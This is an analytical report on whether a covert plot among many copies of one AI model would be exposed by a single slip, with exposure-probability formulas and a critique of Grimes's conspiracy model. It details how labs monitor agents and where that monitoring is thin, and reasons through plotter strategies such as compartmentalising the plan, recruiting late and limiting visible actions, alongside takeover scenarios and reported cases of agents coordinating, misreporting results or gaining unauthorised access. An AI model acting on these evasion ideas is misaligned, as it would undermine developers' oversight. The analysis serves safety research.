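# How one careless or defecting AI instance could expose a collective plot

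## Many copies of one model, and what a shared plot among them would be

AI companies run thousands of copies of the same model at once, on different tasks. Most of these copies write code, run experiments or answer questions, and people pay little attention to any one of them. Researchers in AI safety, who study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, worry that many copies might work together against the company that made them. As in a human conspiracy, any member could expose the plot, for example by acting too early or telling someone. How much this weakness improves safety depends on what the copies have in common, what passes between them, and who reads the records they leave.

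### One set of weights, many instances

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks. Jared Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, credits this second stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a similar simplified account, in which a developer pretrains a model and then draws out its abilities in different contexts by prompting it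 or training it further. Two models with the same pretraining but different later training are therefore related, but they are not copies in the strict sense, which requires both stages to be the same.

To run the model, a computer loads the weights and feeds in a piece of text called the context. It calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. An AI agent runs the same loop with access to tools. Some of the text the model produces is a command, such as one to run a program or open a web page. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the context for the next round.

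An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task, context and record of actions. Starting another instance takes more computing power but no new training. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes how Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity tests at Anthropic in 2024, clicked a button on his laptop and launched a thousand copies of one program, each with specific instructions to break into a simulated target and steal data.

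Those thousand copies had the same weights, and so the same knowledge, skills and tendencies, but they ran under different conditions. Two instances may have different tasks and tools. For example, one can read a company's whole store of code, while another can only search the web. They may also have different budgets, meaning limits on how long they can run or how much text they can produce, so that one finishes a long piece of work and another stops halfway. Even two instances with identical instructions diverge, because the computer draws each token at random. If the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to some odd step, and 30,000 instances reach exactly that point, about 30 of them will take it. Their contexts then differ from the others', which affects everything they produce later.

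An instance cannot directly observe what its copies are doing. The weights do not change while the model runs, so they cannot pass on what one instance reads or does, and each context is separate even when the same machine processes many at once. During that time, an instance can learn about another only from information that enters its context. The information may come through a message tool the developer provides, or from a "manager" instance that hands out work and collects the results. It may also come through a channel that nobody designed for the purpose, such as a shared folder, a comment in a code file or a public website that several instances can edit. Training is a slower route, if the developer trains a later model on the records of earlier instances.

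An instance with no channel to another copy can still guess what that copy would do. It can work out what it would do in the copy's situation and infer that the copy would probably do the same. The guess may be good, since both have the same weights, but the instance cannot see the copy's context.

### How many there are, and what they work on

In September 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of this scale in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. That count covers only one platform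 and leaves out the instances that serve Anthropic's customers. The number of separate instances over a month must also be higher, because new agents start as others finish their tasks.

The agents made more than a billion decisions in August. If the 30,000 places on that platform account for all of them, each place averaged roughly a thousand a day.

Apexa Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports, from the company's filing with the US financial regulator, that the value of internal Claude use at customer prices rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. This doesn't show how many more instances were running, because longer or more expensive runs also raise the figure. According to the same filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and the company also uses it to process training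 data and to automate evaluations and safety audits. Instances of one model therefore do part of the work that would catch misconduct by other instances of that model or by its successors. This access probably matters more to a plot against the developer than the number of instances does.

### What developers can see, and who reads it

The main evidence of what an instance did is its transcript, which records its actions and, if the developer keeps it, its written reasoning. Current models typically write out intermediate steps before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, can show why an instance took a step, but it may be incomplete or inaccurate. Outside the transcript, network logs show which computers an instance contacted, and security software raises an alarm when a program opens files it shouldn't. Developers can also examine the numbers inside the model while it runs.

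The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as they intend, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Effective monitoring would detect honest mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and the pursuit of a strategy that nobody approved. A plot falls into the last category, though a monitor may first detect it as an apparent mistake or an attempt at an unauthorised action.

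A monitor, in the sense used here, is a person or a program that reads transcripts or system activity and raises alarms. Today it is mostly a program, and often another language model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe it as common practice for a language model to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, alongside traditional security and network monitoring. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) sets out how OpenAI stacks its layers:

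- Small detectors, or probes, read the model's internal activity.
- A model reads the conversation and the chain of thought.
- An investigating agent reconstructs any suspicious case.
- For sensitive work, the system also compares the case with network logs.

According to the same account, Anthropic reviews internal transcripts after the fact, using models weaker than the ones being monitored. For some traffic, it checks only a sample.

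A monitor can block an action before it takes effect or review it afterwards. Every action of Anthropic's agents first passes through an online monitor. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building* also reports that this monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. Over a billion decisions, that comes to more than 21,000 blocks in a month. The figure does not separate real misconduct from false alarms. A second system reads records afterwards and, according to Mint, sends roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a human.

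People read little of what agents produce because there is so much of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August agents at the company did six hours of interactive work for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their own agents produced. Reviewing old records is also expensive. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* mentions a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day for OpenAI's review of past agent activity, which the company began after its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites. A transcript that would reveal a plot may therefore go unread for a long time. Taylor and colleagues also report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

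### Misalignment and scheming

A model is misaligned when it acts on aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend. Scheming is the narrower case in which a misaligned model deliberately hides its misalignment, for example by behaving well whenever it expects people to be watching. In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger set out to build a harmless example, a version of Claude with a public goal of giving helpful answers and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that the purpose was to find out whether standard training would remove the deception.

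The distinction matters because not every member of a plot has to be a schemer. An instance may join in a forbidden shortcut just to finish its task, with no hidden motive beyond that.

### Three things that people call a plot

In this report, a plot is a plan that several instances pursue against the developer's wishes and that depends on humans not learning of it in time. People use the word for situations that work quite differently, as one example can show. Suppose a developer asks its agents to maintain the software that screens agents' actions, and a gap appears in it that lets forbidden actions through.

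The gap may come from instances that communicate and plan. One leaves a proposal in a shared code file, and others read it and divide the work. One instance weakens the filter, another approves the change, and several more wait for a signal to use the gap. This case is closest to a human conspiracy because it can have roles and a timetable, and it leaves messages behind. Whatever a member has read about the plan is in its context, so if the developer stores transcripts, a single one can point to the other members.

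Or the instances may never communicate. Each one that works on the filter leaves the same gap, and each one that reviews the code lets the gap through, because the same weights respond to similar situations in similar ways. A search for secret messages would find nothing, and an instance that confessed could describe only its own conduct and its guesses about the others. But if the cause lies in the weights, one discovered gap gives the developer reason to check everything the model has worked on.

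Whether this second situation counts as a plot is debatable. Two people who lose each other at a railway station may both wait under the clock because each thinks the other is likely to do the same. An instance that leaves a gap because it expects its copies to keep quiet and use it is acting similarly, and it seems fair to call that a plan even though nobody proposed it. An instance that leaves the gap because of a bad habit has no plan, and thirty thousand such instances amount to a widespread defect. The code may look identical in both cases, so written reasoning, if it is honest, may be the only readily available evidence for telling them apart.

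Finally, an instance can join a plot already under way. While doing an ordinary task, it finds notes about the gap in a folder it shares with other instances, which left them there, and it uses what it has read. It took no part in the planning and may not know how many others are involved. Agents do share information in roughly this way. Diario TI refers to its own earlier report that OpenAI agents had shared security flaws weeks before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A plot that grows this way gains members, but each newcomer learns of it before anyone can know how that newcomer will respond.

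These situations can blend, since instances with the same disposition may need only a short message to start acting together. They are also hard to monitor, because a monitor that reads one transcript at a time may find nothing unusual in any step. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that current systems are likely to miss several behaviours, including coordination that is visible only at the level of the group.

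A slip is any act or statement by one instance, careless or deliberate, that could reveal a plot. The number of instances is a reason to expect that at least one will slip, since even a tiny chance per decision adds up over a billion decisions a month. That reasoning is strongest when each instance's chance of slipping is independent of the others', but copies with the same weights may all stay silent for the same reason. A slip is also unlikely to expose the plot if nobody reads the transcript, or if the reader takes it for one agent's mistake.

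## The argument that one careless member exposes the whole plot

Holden Karnofsky and Eric Drexler each supplied part of the argument that a careless member would expose a plot among many AIs, but neither stated it in full. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, expected some warning signs but doubted that people could use them to prevent a takeover. Drexler, who wrote on the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that large groups of AIs would find it hard to collude, but he had in mind groups quite unlike thousands of copies of one model.

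### Karnofsky on warning signs

In a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky set aside why AIs might turn against people, assumed that they would coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asked whether they could win. His answer rests largely on how many AIs there could be. If training a human-level model takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second, the computing power used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year, more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google. On this view a large membership makes a plot stronger, whereas the exposure argument treats it as a weakness.

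Karnofsky wrote that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, but that people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. Until then, would-be rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. AIs could likewise behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. In his scenario, a bug or an error occasionally leads an AI to try to steal, lie or exploit a security hole, but people catch it and the world goes on using AI.

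One objection to the comparison with civil war is that an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, whereas a civil war divides people who want different things. Clear warning signs of a takeover should therefore unite people against it. This is some reason for hope, although people have often failed to act together against dangers they share. The signs would also have to be clear, because an incident that looks like a fault in one system gives people no reason to unite.

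The essay has little on how AIs would coordinate, beyond the suggestion that they could email one another. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky guessed that many of the AIs' difficulties would come from coordinating, for example across different companies. Copies of one model inside one company could probably coordinate more easily, since they start with the same training.

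### Drexler on fragile collusion

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that collusion among highly capable AIs would be fragile and easy to avoid. He was answering people who thought it hopeless to have several such AIs check one another, because they would all collude. He was writing about "oracles", AIs that only answer questions, and he assumed that developers could control what information reached each one. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (AI Prospects), a later version of the same chapter, Drexler recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

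Both versions list conditions that help or disrupt collusion. The original lists five, and Drexler later added a sixth, communication. The last column below applies these conditions to copies of one model at one company.

| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few | Many | Many |
| Effect of a defector | The others can carry on | One defector ruins the plan | Depends on the plan |
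| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Same weights and training, different tasks |
| Communication | Any two can exchange information | Only a few narrow channels | Depends on tools and shared files |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | One-off, and mostly out of sight | Often long runs of steps, some in shared code |
| Knowledge of the situation | All share it | Many lack it | Same general knowledge, separate contexts |

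The number of copies is the only factor that clearly works against the plotters, since their similarity helps them and the effect of most other factors depends on how the developer organises the work. Drexler relied on more than numbers. He would have different models propose answers and others criticise them, so that any one critic could spoil a deception. Each system would handle its question with no memory of earlier ones, and would typically know little about the wider situation. Running more copies does not by itself provide any of these safeguards. Drexler also became more cautious about numbers. In 2019 he wrote that the potential for successful collusion falls as the number of actors rises, but in the later version he wrote only that more actors "can make" it harder.

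Developers have had trouble keeping the channels between instances narrow. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts AISI's finding that instances of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. The instances also used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

Other writers doubt that differences between AIs would prevent collusion. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* mentions two common explanations of how artificial general intelligences (AIs that can do most intellectual work) might cooperate despite having different goals. Each might predict that the other reasons as it does, and cooperate without exchanging a message, or they might inspect each other's code to establish trust. The essay treats both as plausible but unnecessary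 for its case. Drexler had already argued that AIs clever enough to infer that others like them existed would also infer the existence of AIs unlike them, including judges and competitors, and would see that collusion was risky or unworkable.

This dispute is mostly about whether AIs would choose to cooperate. A careless member that wants the plot to succeed could still expose it by accident, for example by leaving a note in the wrong folder. Copies with the same goals have less reason to defect, but they can still make mistakes.

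### The five premises

Taken together, these ideas lead to an argument that a large plot would probably fail. It has five premises:

1. The plot needs many instances.
2. Each instance has some chance of a slip.
3. The slips are independent enough for the risk to add up.
4. Someone detects a slip and understands that it belongs to a plot.
5. Humans then act in time to stop it.

A plot may need fewer instances than a company runs. A plan to weaken one security filter might involve only the few agents that maintain it, out of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 research agents. Cold Takes describes an extreme case in which people run very few AIs and a single one breaks into enough servers to copy itself. It then recruits human allies, earns money and rents more machines. This plot starts with one member, and the later members run on computers where the original developer keeps no transcripts. The first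 premise therefore holds only if a plot needs many members and they join while the developer can still observe them.

The argument also requires every member to have some chance of slipping during the plot. One way to slip is to act before the others are ready. Instances that see different evidence will disagree about whether the time is right, and the first to act is likely to be one that overestimates the chances of success. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the prize. The effect would be weaker if models learned to judge their chances accurately before they became capable of a takeover.

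Independence matters because a thousand copies that always respond alike provide about as many chances of exposure as one copy. Partial independence is enough, as long as differences in task, context or chance make some copies slip where others would not.

Exposing a plot requires evidence and someone to examine it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky describes an AI disaster that nobody recognises as one. Many business customers use AI under agreements that no record of their use will be kept. An AI working for such a customer could do serious damage with a person's login, and investigators would have no log to show that the person was innocent. The AI might choose that customer for this reason. People would see the damage without learning about the plot.

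The last premise holds only if people have the means, the will and enough time to intervene. Whoever discovers the plot must be able to find the other members or shut them all down, and must persuade others to accept the loss of systems they rely on.

### The weakest member, or all of them together

The claim that a plot is only as covert as its least cautious member may mean either of two things. To compare them, let a member's chance of staying hidden be the probability that humans do not learn of the plot through that member. This depends on how likely the member is to slip and how likely humans are to detect and understand a slip. If both probabilities are 0.1, the member's chance of staying hidden is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

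Taken literally, the saying means that a plot's chance of staying hidden equals the lowest chance among its members. The stronger reading multiplies all the members' chances together, which is correct if they slip independently. In a plot of 100 members where one has a 0.5 chance of staying hidden and the others each have a 0.99 chance, the literal reading gives the plot a 0.5 chance, while the stronger reading gives 0.5 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.185.

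The careful members account for the difference. Each adds only a 1% risk of exposure, but the chance that all 99 stay hidden is about 37%. If the plotters replaced the careless member with another careful one, the minimum would rise to 0.99, and the plot would look almost safe by that measure. The product would roughly double, but only to 0.37, so the plot would still probably be exposed.

The plot's chance of staying hidden can't exceed that of its most careless member, however the slips are related, because the plot stays hidden only if that member does. The chance reaches this limit if the careful members slip only when the careless one does, since the other 99 then add no risk. If copies tend to slip together, but not always, the chance in the example would normally be between 0.185 and 0.5.

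The true chance can also be lower than the product. Suppose one of two instances must do a risky job each time, each is equally likely to be chosen, and whichever does it always gives the plot away. Each instance has a 0.5 chance of staying hidden, so the product is 0.25, but the plot's true chance of staying hidden is zero because one of them always does the job. Multiplying the chances is therefore reliable only if the instances' slips are independent.

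A larger plot is more likely to be exposed under either reading. When only the least careful member counts, a newcomer adds risk only if it is more careless than everyone already in the plot, and a larger group is more likely to include such a member. When the chances multiply, even the most careful newcomer adds a little risk. Among copies of one model, the least cautious member is probably careless because of its situation, such as a confusing task or instructions that lead it to report everything it does.

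### Three hard cases

#### Copies that never plan

Suppose every copy of a model would try to seize control of its servers if it came to a certain conclusion, but none has reached it yet. Reaching it might take longer reflection than any test allowed, or a news event that thousands of instances read about on the same day. Until then, no instance has a plan to hide. An honest copy would truthfully deny having one if asked, and its transcript would not contain one. The chance of a slip is therefore zero, no matter how many instances are running.

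The developer gets a chance to respond only if the copies change at different times. Some may reflect for longer or see the news sooner, and the first to act may alert the developer to a danger in their shared weights. The alert is less useful if the others follow soon after.

Deliberate waiting looks much the same from outside. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky suggests that an AI's best strategy may be to stay helpful, harmless and honest until people have put it in charge of nearly everything, including most of the world's code. Researchers might find signs of deceptive thinking inside the model, but he doubts that they would have convincing evidence without any bad behaviour to point to. The exposure argument still has some force, because a waiting schemer could give away its secret in its written reasoning or by confessing, but a monitor would have no failed thefts or break-ins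 to catch.

#### Members that know only a fragment

Plotters can also limit what each member knows. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude in a spying campaign. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the group got around Claude's safeguards by having it split the work into tasks that looked harmless, which other Claude agents then carried out. The plot was the hackers', but AIs could divide up a plot of their own in the same way. An instance that described its work fully and honestly would then describe an ordinary task.

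Telling only a few instances about the plan greatly reduces the number that could reveal it. If 1,000 instances know the plan, and each independently has a 0.99 chance of keeping it hidden, the chance that the plot stays hidden is about 0.00004. If only ten know and the others have nothing to reveal, the chance is about 0.90. But the other 990 may leave traces that a monitor could piece together by comparing many transcripts.

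The instance that divided the work is the weak point because its context contains the whole plan. Some plots may have no planner to catch, because agents could drift into a dangerous goal step by step, each responding to what the others have done. The Foundation recalls a warning from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) that groups of agents could develop dangerous goals that belong to no single member.

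#### Plots that no longer need secrecy

Cold Takes also describes AIs that set up a headquarters where they control the servers and factories. Human allies might own it on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise the danger. As it grew, people could see that the AIs there were gathering resources and doing some unethical things, but might still be unsure how serious the threat was. They might also hesitate to attack for fear of retaliation, as governments hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today, so a confession at that stage would come too late to help much.

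A plan that can succeed in full view is no longer a plot in the sense used here, because it doesn't depend on secrecy. But the AIs would first have to reach the point where they no longer need secrecy, and until then exposure could stop them. The more secret work they must do before that point, the stronger the argument is. If they have to spend a year stealing computing power and moving money, one of them may slip up during that year. If people willingly give them control, as in Karnofsky's do-nothing strategy, they may need to do almost nothing in secret.

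### Would sloppy work spoil a plot?

Today's AIs make it easy to imagine a careless plotter. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current AI systems oversell their results, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger or harder tasks.

A takeover would be about as large and difficult as a task can be. If the same habits carried over, one instance might report that it had disabled an alarm when it had only edited a settings file, and the others would act on the false report. A plot whose members mainly tried to impress one another could also fail the way Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes's blood-testing company, did. Holmes deceived investors for years, but the product never worked and the company collapsed.

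How far an AI's sloppiness on assigned tasks would carry over to a plot depends on the cause. The AI may lack the skill to do better, or it may have the skill but no aim of its own that doing the task well would serve, perhaps because training rewarded it for results that looked good. In the second case, it could work much more carefully on a plot that served its own aims. Current systems probably have both problems to some degree.

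The main reply to the sloppiness argument is that AIs may become less sloppy as they become more capable. An AI that could run the research and manufacturing for a robot army without human help would have to find its own errors and keep a long project on course, and it could use those abilities in a takeover. It might still do poor safety research, where people find the results hard to check, but only because doing so suited its aims.

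The disagreement then depends on whether people discover the AIs' weaknesses before or after handing over control. AIs that remain careless at difficult, hard-to-check work may never run an army, because they would fail at ordinary parts of the job such as buying equipment from dishonest suppliers. People would have good reason to keep control, and an attempted takeover would probably fail. But people might instead hand over control because the AIs do well at tasks that are easy to check, such as writing code that passes its tests, and discover the weaknesses later. This seems realistic, since companies already give AI agents a large share of their programming despite the faults that Redwood Research describes.

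Even if carelessness ruined a plot, people might not learn that there had been one. Someone who sees agents botch their work every day is likely to assume that a botched step in a plot is another ordinary error. More careful AIs would make fewer mistakes, but a strange action by a usually reliable agent should be harder to dismiss as an error.

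## How the chance of exposure grows with the number of instances

An agent that makes one revealing mistake in 27 years of continuous work is careful by most standards. If a company ran 30,000 such agents, they would still make about three of these mistakes a day. Whether the mistakes ruin a plot depends on how many of them people notice and understand, and on how long the plot has to stay secret.

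### The formula under independence

Let *p* be the chance that one instance slips on a given day, and *d* the chance that people detect the slip and understand that it belongs to a plot. An instance then exposes the plot on that day with probability *pd*. A plot with *N* instances that lasts *T* days runs for *NT* instance-days, and it stays hidden only if every one of them passes without exposure. If the slips are independent, the probabilities multiply:

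chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *pd*)ᴺᵀ

When *pd* is small, the chance of exposure is very close to 1 − exp(−*pdNT*). The product *pdNT* is the expected number of slips that people detect and understand over the life of the plot. The chance of exposure is 63% when this product equals 1 and 95% when it equals 3.

Suppose that *p* is 1 in 10,000, *d* is 0.1 and the plot lasts 30 days. These values are illustrative, not measured. With 1,000 instances, there would be three slips on average, of which people would understand 0.3, and the chance of exposure would be about 26%. With 30,000 instances, roughly the number of research agents that Anthropic ran at once in August 2026, there would be 90 slips on average, of which people would understand nine, and the chance of exposure would be over 99.9%.

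The result depends heavily on *pd*, as the chances of exposure over 30 days show:

| *pd* per instance-day | 1,000 instances | 30,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (the example) | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | 59% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 8.6% |

If the guess for *pd* is a hundred times too high, a plot that looked certain to fail will probably stay hidden. Under the formula, a large number of instances can make up for a small chance of exposure per instance, but we can't tell from the formula whether this happens in any actual company.

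The same formula also gives how reliable the plotters would have to be. For 30,000 instances to have a 95% chance of keeping a plot hidden for 30 days, *pdNT* must be below about 0.051, so *pd* must be below about 6 in 100 million per instance-day. If people still understand one slip in ten, each instance can slip only about once in 4,800 years. The plotters could hardly confirm this reliability in advance, because they would need about 53 million instance-days without an exposure to be 95% confident that *pd* was low enough. That is almost five years of work for 30,000 instances.

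If some instances are more careless than others, *pdNT* becomes the sum of their separate chances. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 instances have confusing tasks and slip on one day in a hundred, while the rest slip on one day in 10,000. The 300 produce three slips a day, about as many as the other 29,700 combined.

### What the plotters could change

The chance of exposure depends on *N* and *T* only through their product, so a given level of secrecy limits the total number of instance-days a plot can use. With the illustrative inputs, a plot with a 95% chance of staying hidden can use about 5,100 instance-days. That could be 170 instances for a month, 1,000 instances for five days, or 30,000 instances for about four hours.

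The plotters could also bring members in late. A plot that starts with one instance and doubles every day has 32,768 members on the sixteenth day, but only 65,535 instance-days have accumulated by the end of that day, half of them on the last day. Its chance of exposure is about 48%, compared with over 99.9% for 30,000 members who all know the plan for a month. This calculation understates the chance of exposure, because recruiting takes messages or shared notes, and any of these could reveal the plot.

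A third option is to take fewer actions that anyone could see. An instance on Anthropic's main internal platform makes roughly a thousand decisions a day, so if every decision carried the same risk, a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping each day would mean about 1 in 10 million per decision. If only a few of those decisions serve the plot, the daily chance should be much lower. Suppose each of 1,000 instances leaves a gap in some code on one day and does nothing more for the plot. If they risk exposure only on that day, the chance of exposure falls from 26% to about 1%. But the gaps stay in the code, and a reviewer may find one long after the instance that left it has finished.

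### The trade between size and power

Adding instances to a plot does not raise the chance of exposure if they shorten the plot in proportion. For example, if the plotters have 9,000 instance-days of work to do, the chance of exposure is 8.6% whether they use 300 instances for 30 days or 3,000 instances for three days.

This balance no longer holds when there is a delay. If every member must know the plan for ten days before the work starts, the small plot uses 12,000 instance-days and has an 11% risk of exposure, while the large one uses 39,000 and has a 32% risk. Work that instances cannot divide has the same effect, because extra members add risk without getting the work done sooner. Size helps most when the plotters can recruit quickly, split the work cleanly and act immediately.

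Some plots need members for power as well as speed, for example to control many systems at the same moment. Suppose a 30-day plot with 10,000 members is certain to work if it stays hidden, and a smaller plot's chance is proportional to its size. With the same values of *p* and *d* as before, its prospects are:

| Members | Chance of staying hidden | Chance of working if hidden | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
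| 1,000 | 74% | 10% | 7.4% |
| 3,333 | 37% | 33% | 12.3% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 100% | 5.0% |

The plot is most likely to succeed with 1/(*pdT*) members, or about 3,333. Adding members helps the plot until it reaches that size, after which the added risk of exposure outweighs the added power. If the developer doubles *d*, both the best size and the plot's highest chance of success fall by half.

The effect is much greater on a plot that needs at least 10,000 members. Doubling *d* cuts its chance of staying secret from 5% to about 0.25%. For a plot that needs only ten instances, such as the few that maintain a security filter, doubling *d* raises the risk of exposure from 0.3% to 0.6%, which would hardly deter anyone.

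### Grimes's model of human conspiracies

Human conspiracies offer some evidence of how often members of a large group give a secret away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applied a similar formula to claims such as a faked moon landing, to show that they would require more people than could plausibly keep quiet. The paper, which appeared in the journal PLOS ONE, gives the chance *L* that a conspiracy of *N* people has failed after *t* years as

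*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ])

Here *p* is each person's chance of leaking the conspiracy in a year, by accident or on purpose. Grimes assumes that any leak from a member ends the conspiracy, so his *p* corresponds to *pd* in the formula for instances.

To estimate the leak rate *p*, Grimes used three conspiracies that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. Grimes assumed that each conspiracy's chance of failure had reached at least 50% by the time it was exposed, and worked backwards to the lowest leak rate that would fit.

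| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The rates follow correctly from the inputs, and the highest is 60 times the lowest. Grimes used the lowest rate in his predictions to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For a moon-landing hoax involving 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce, the formula gives a 95% chance of failure within 3.7 years.

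The paper's general conclusion, that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, is harder to derive from its numbers. At the lowest rate, a conspiracy of 1,000 has a 5% chance of failing within about 12.6 years and takes roughly 170 years to reach even odds. Grimes sets 5% as the most risk a conspiracy should run, which limits it to 2,521 people over five years (a table in the paper has 2,531, apparently a misprint) or 1,257 over ten. But a 5% risk is far from making exposure probable. At the FBI rate, the same 1,000 people would reach even odds in about three years, so the conclusion depends largely on which case one takes as typical.

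The formula also behaves oddly for very large groups. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, so it can never exceed 1, however many people join. Counting every person-year separately, as the formula for instances counts every instance-day, would cut the moon-landing figure from 3.7 years to about 1.8. The problem is clearer in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), which uses almost the same leak rate but counts in weeks. With about 2.1 million telecoms workers, the chance of exposure reaches 50% in five weeks, whereas counting in years would make it about 36 weeks. For groups of a few thousand, the choice of unit makes little difference.

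#### The correction

The 2016 paper had a more serious error in its treatment of secrets whose keepers die or disappear. In one example, 5,000 people share a secret and half of those remaining are lost every ten years. The chance that the secret had come out rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed conspiracy cannot become secret again. Robbins (2017) made this point in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. A reader, nmrqip (2016), had earlier compared the error to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life if the researchers wait long enough, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*.

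Grimes's original formula applied the number of people left at the end to the whole period. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced this with an integral that adds up the risk at each moment according to how many people then remain. In the example, the corrected formula gives a chance of exposure of about 20% after 14 years, and the chance keeps rising towards 30%. The predictions for groups of constant size, including the one for a moon-landing hoax, did not change.

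The correction also raised the number of people at which a one-off secret passes the 5% limit, from about 650 to 1,328. The new figure applies only to the first ten years, while the old one had no deadline, so the increase doesn't mean that the secret is safer.

### The conspiracies that nobody found

All three of Grimes's cases came to light, and an estimate based only on exposed conspiracies can greatly overstate the chance of exposure. Suppose there are 100 conspiracies, each with a 1% chance of exposure a year. About 22 would be exposed within 25 years, after an average of 12. A researcher who knew only of those 22, and assumed as Grimes did that a conspiracy has even odds of failure by the time it is exposed, would estimate the yearly chance at nearly 6%. Including the other 78 would correct the estimate, but the researcher can't count them because they are still secret.

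Grimes admits that using exposed cases may make his leak rates too high. He thinks his other choices more than make up for this, especially his high headcounts, which lower the estimated rates. His headcount for PRISM includes the NSA's whole staff, though far fewer people probably knew about the programme. If only 300 knew, the leak rate would be about 409 per million rather than 4. The two errors therefore have opposite effects on the estimates, and nothing in the three cases shows which is larger.

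Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects to the headcounts used both to estimate the leak rate and to predict exposure. He sees no reason why all NASA employees would have to know about a faked moon landing, and suggests that a few hundred people might be enough. The errors would roughly cancel if the same share of staff knew the secret in every case, because the inflated headcounts would lower the estimated leak rate and raise the number of potential leakers by the same factor. But that share could easily be a hundred times larger in one institution than in another.

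Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee deception began in 1932. Grimes counts from 1947 because doctors by then had penicillin and withheld it. Forty years of secrecy would give a leak rate of about 2.6 per million, well below the rate Grimes presents as most favourable to conspirators. Hagen concludes that nobody can safely dismiss a theory about a conspiracy of similar size and age. That conclusion goes too far if it means such secrecy is likely, since one long-lived case shows only that it is possible.

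His strongest evidence is that earlier leaks failed to expose the NSA's surveillance. Mark Klein, a technician at the telecoms company AT&T, described the NSA's access to the company's data in 2006, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm before Snowden, but only Snowden had documents that proved it. Since several people had leaked without exposing the surveillance, *d* was well below 1. Grimes's figures are best read as rates of successful exposure, and the rate at which people leak information may be much higher.

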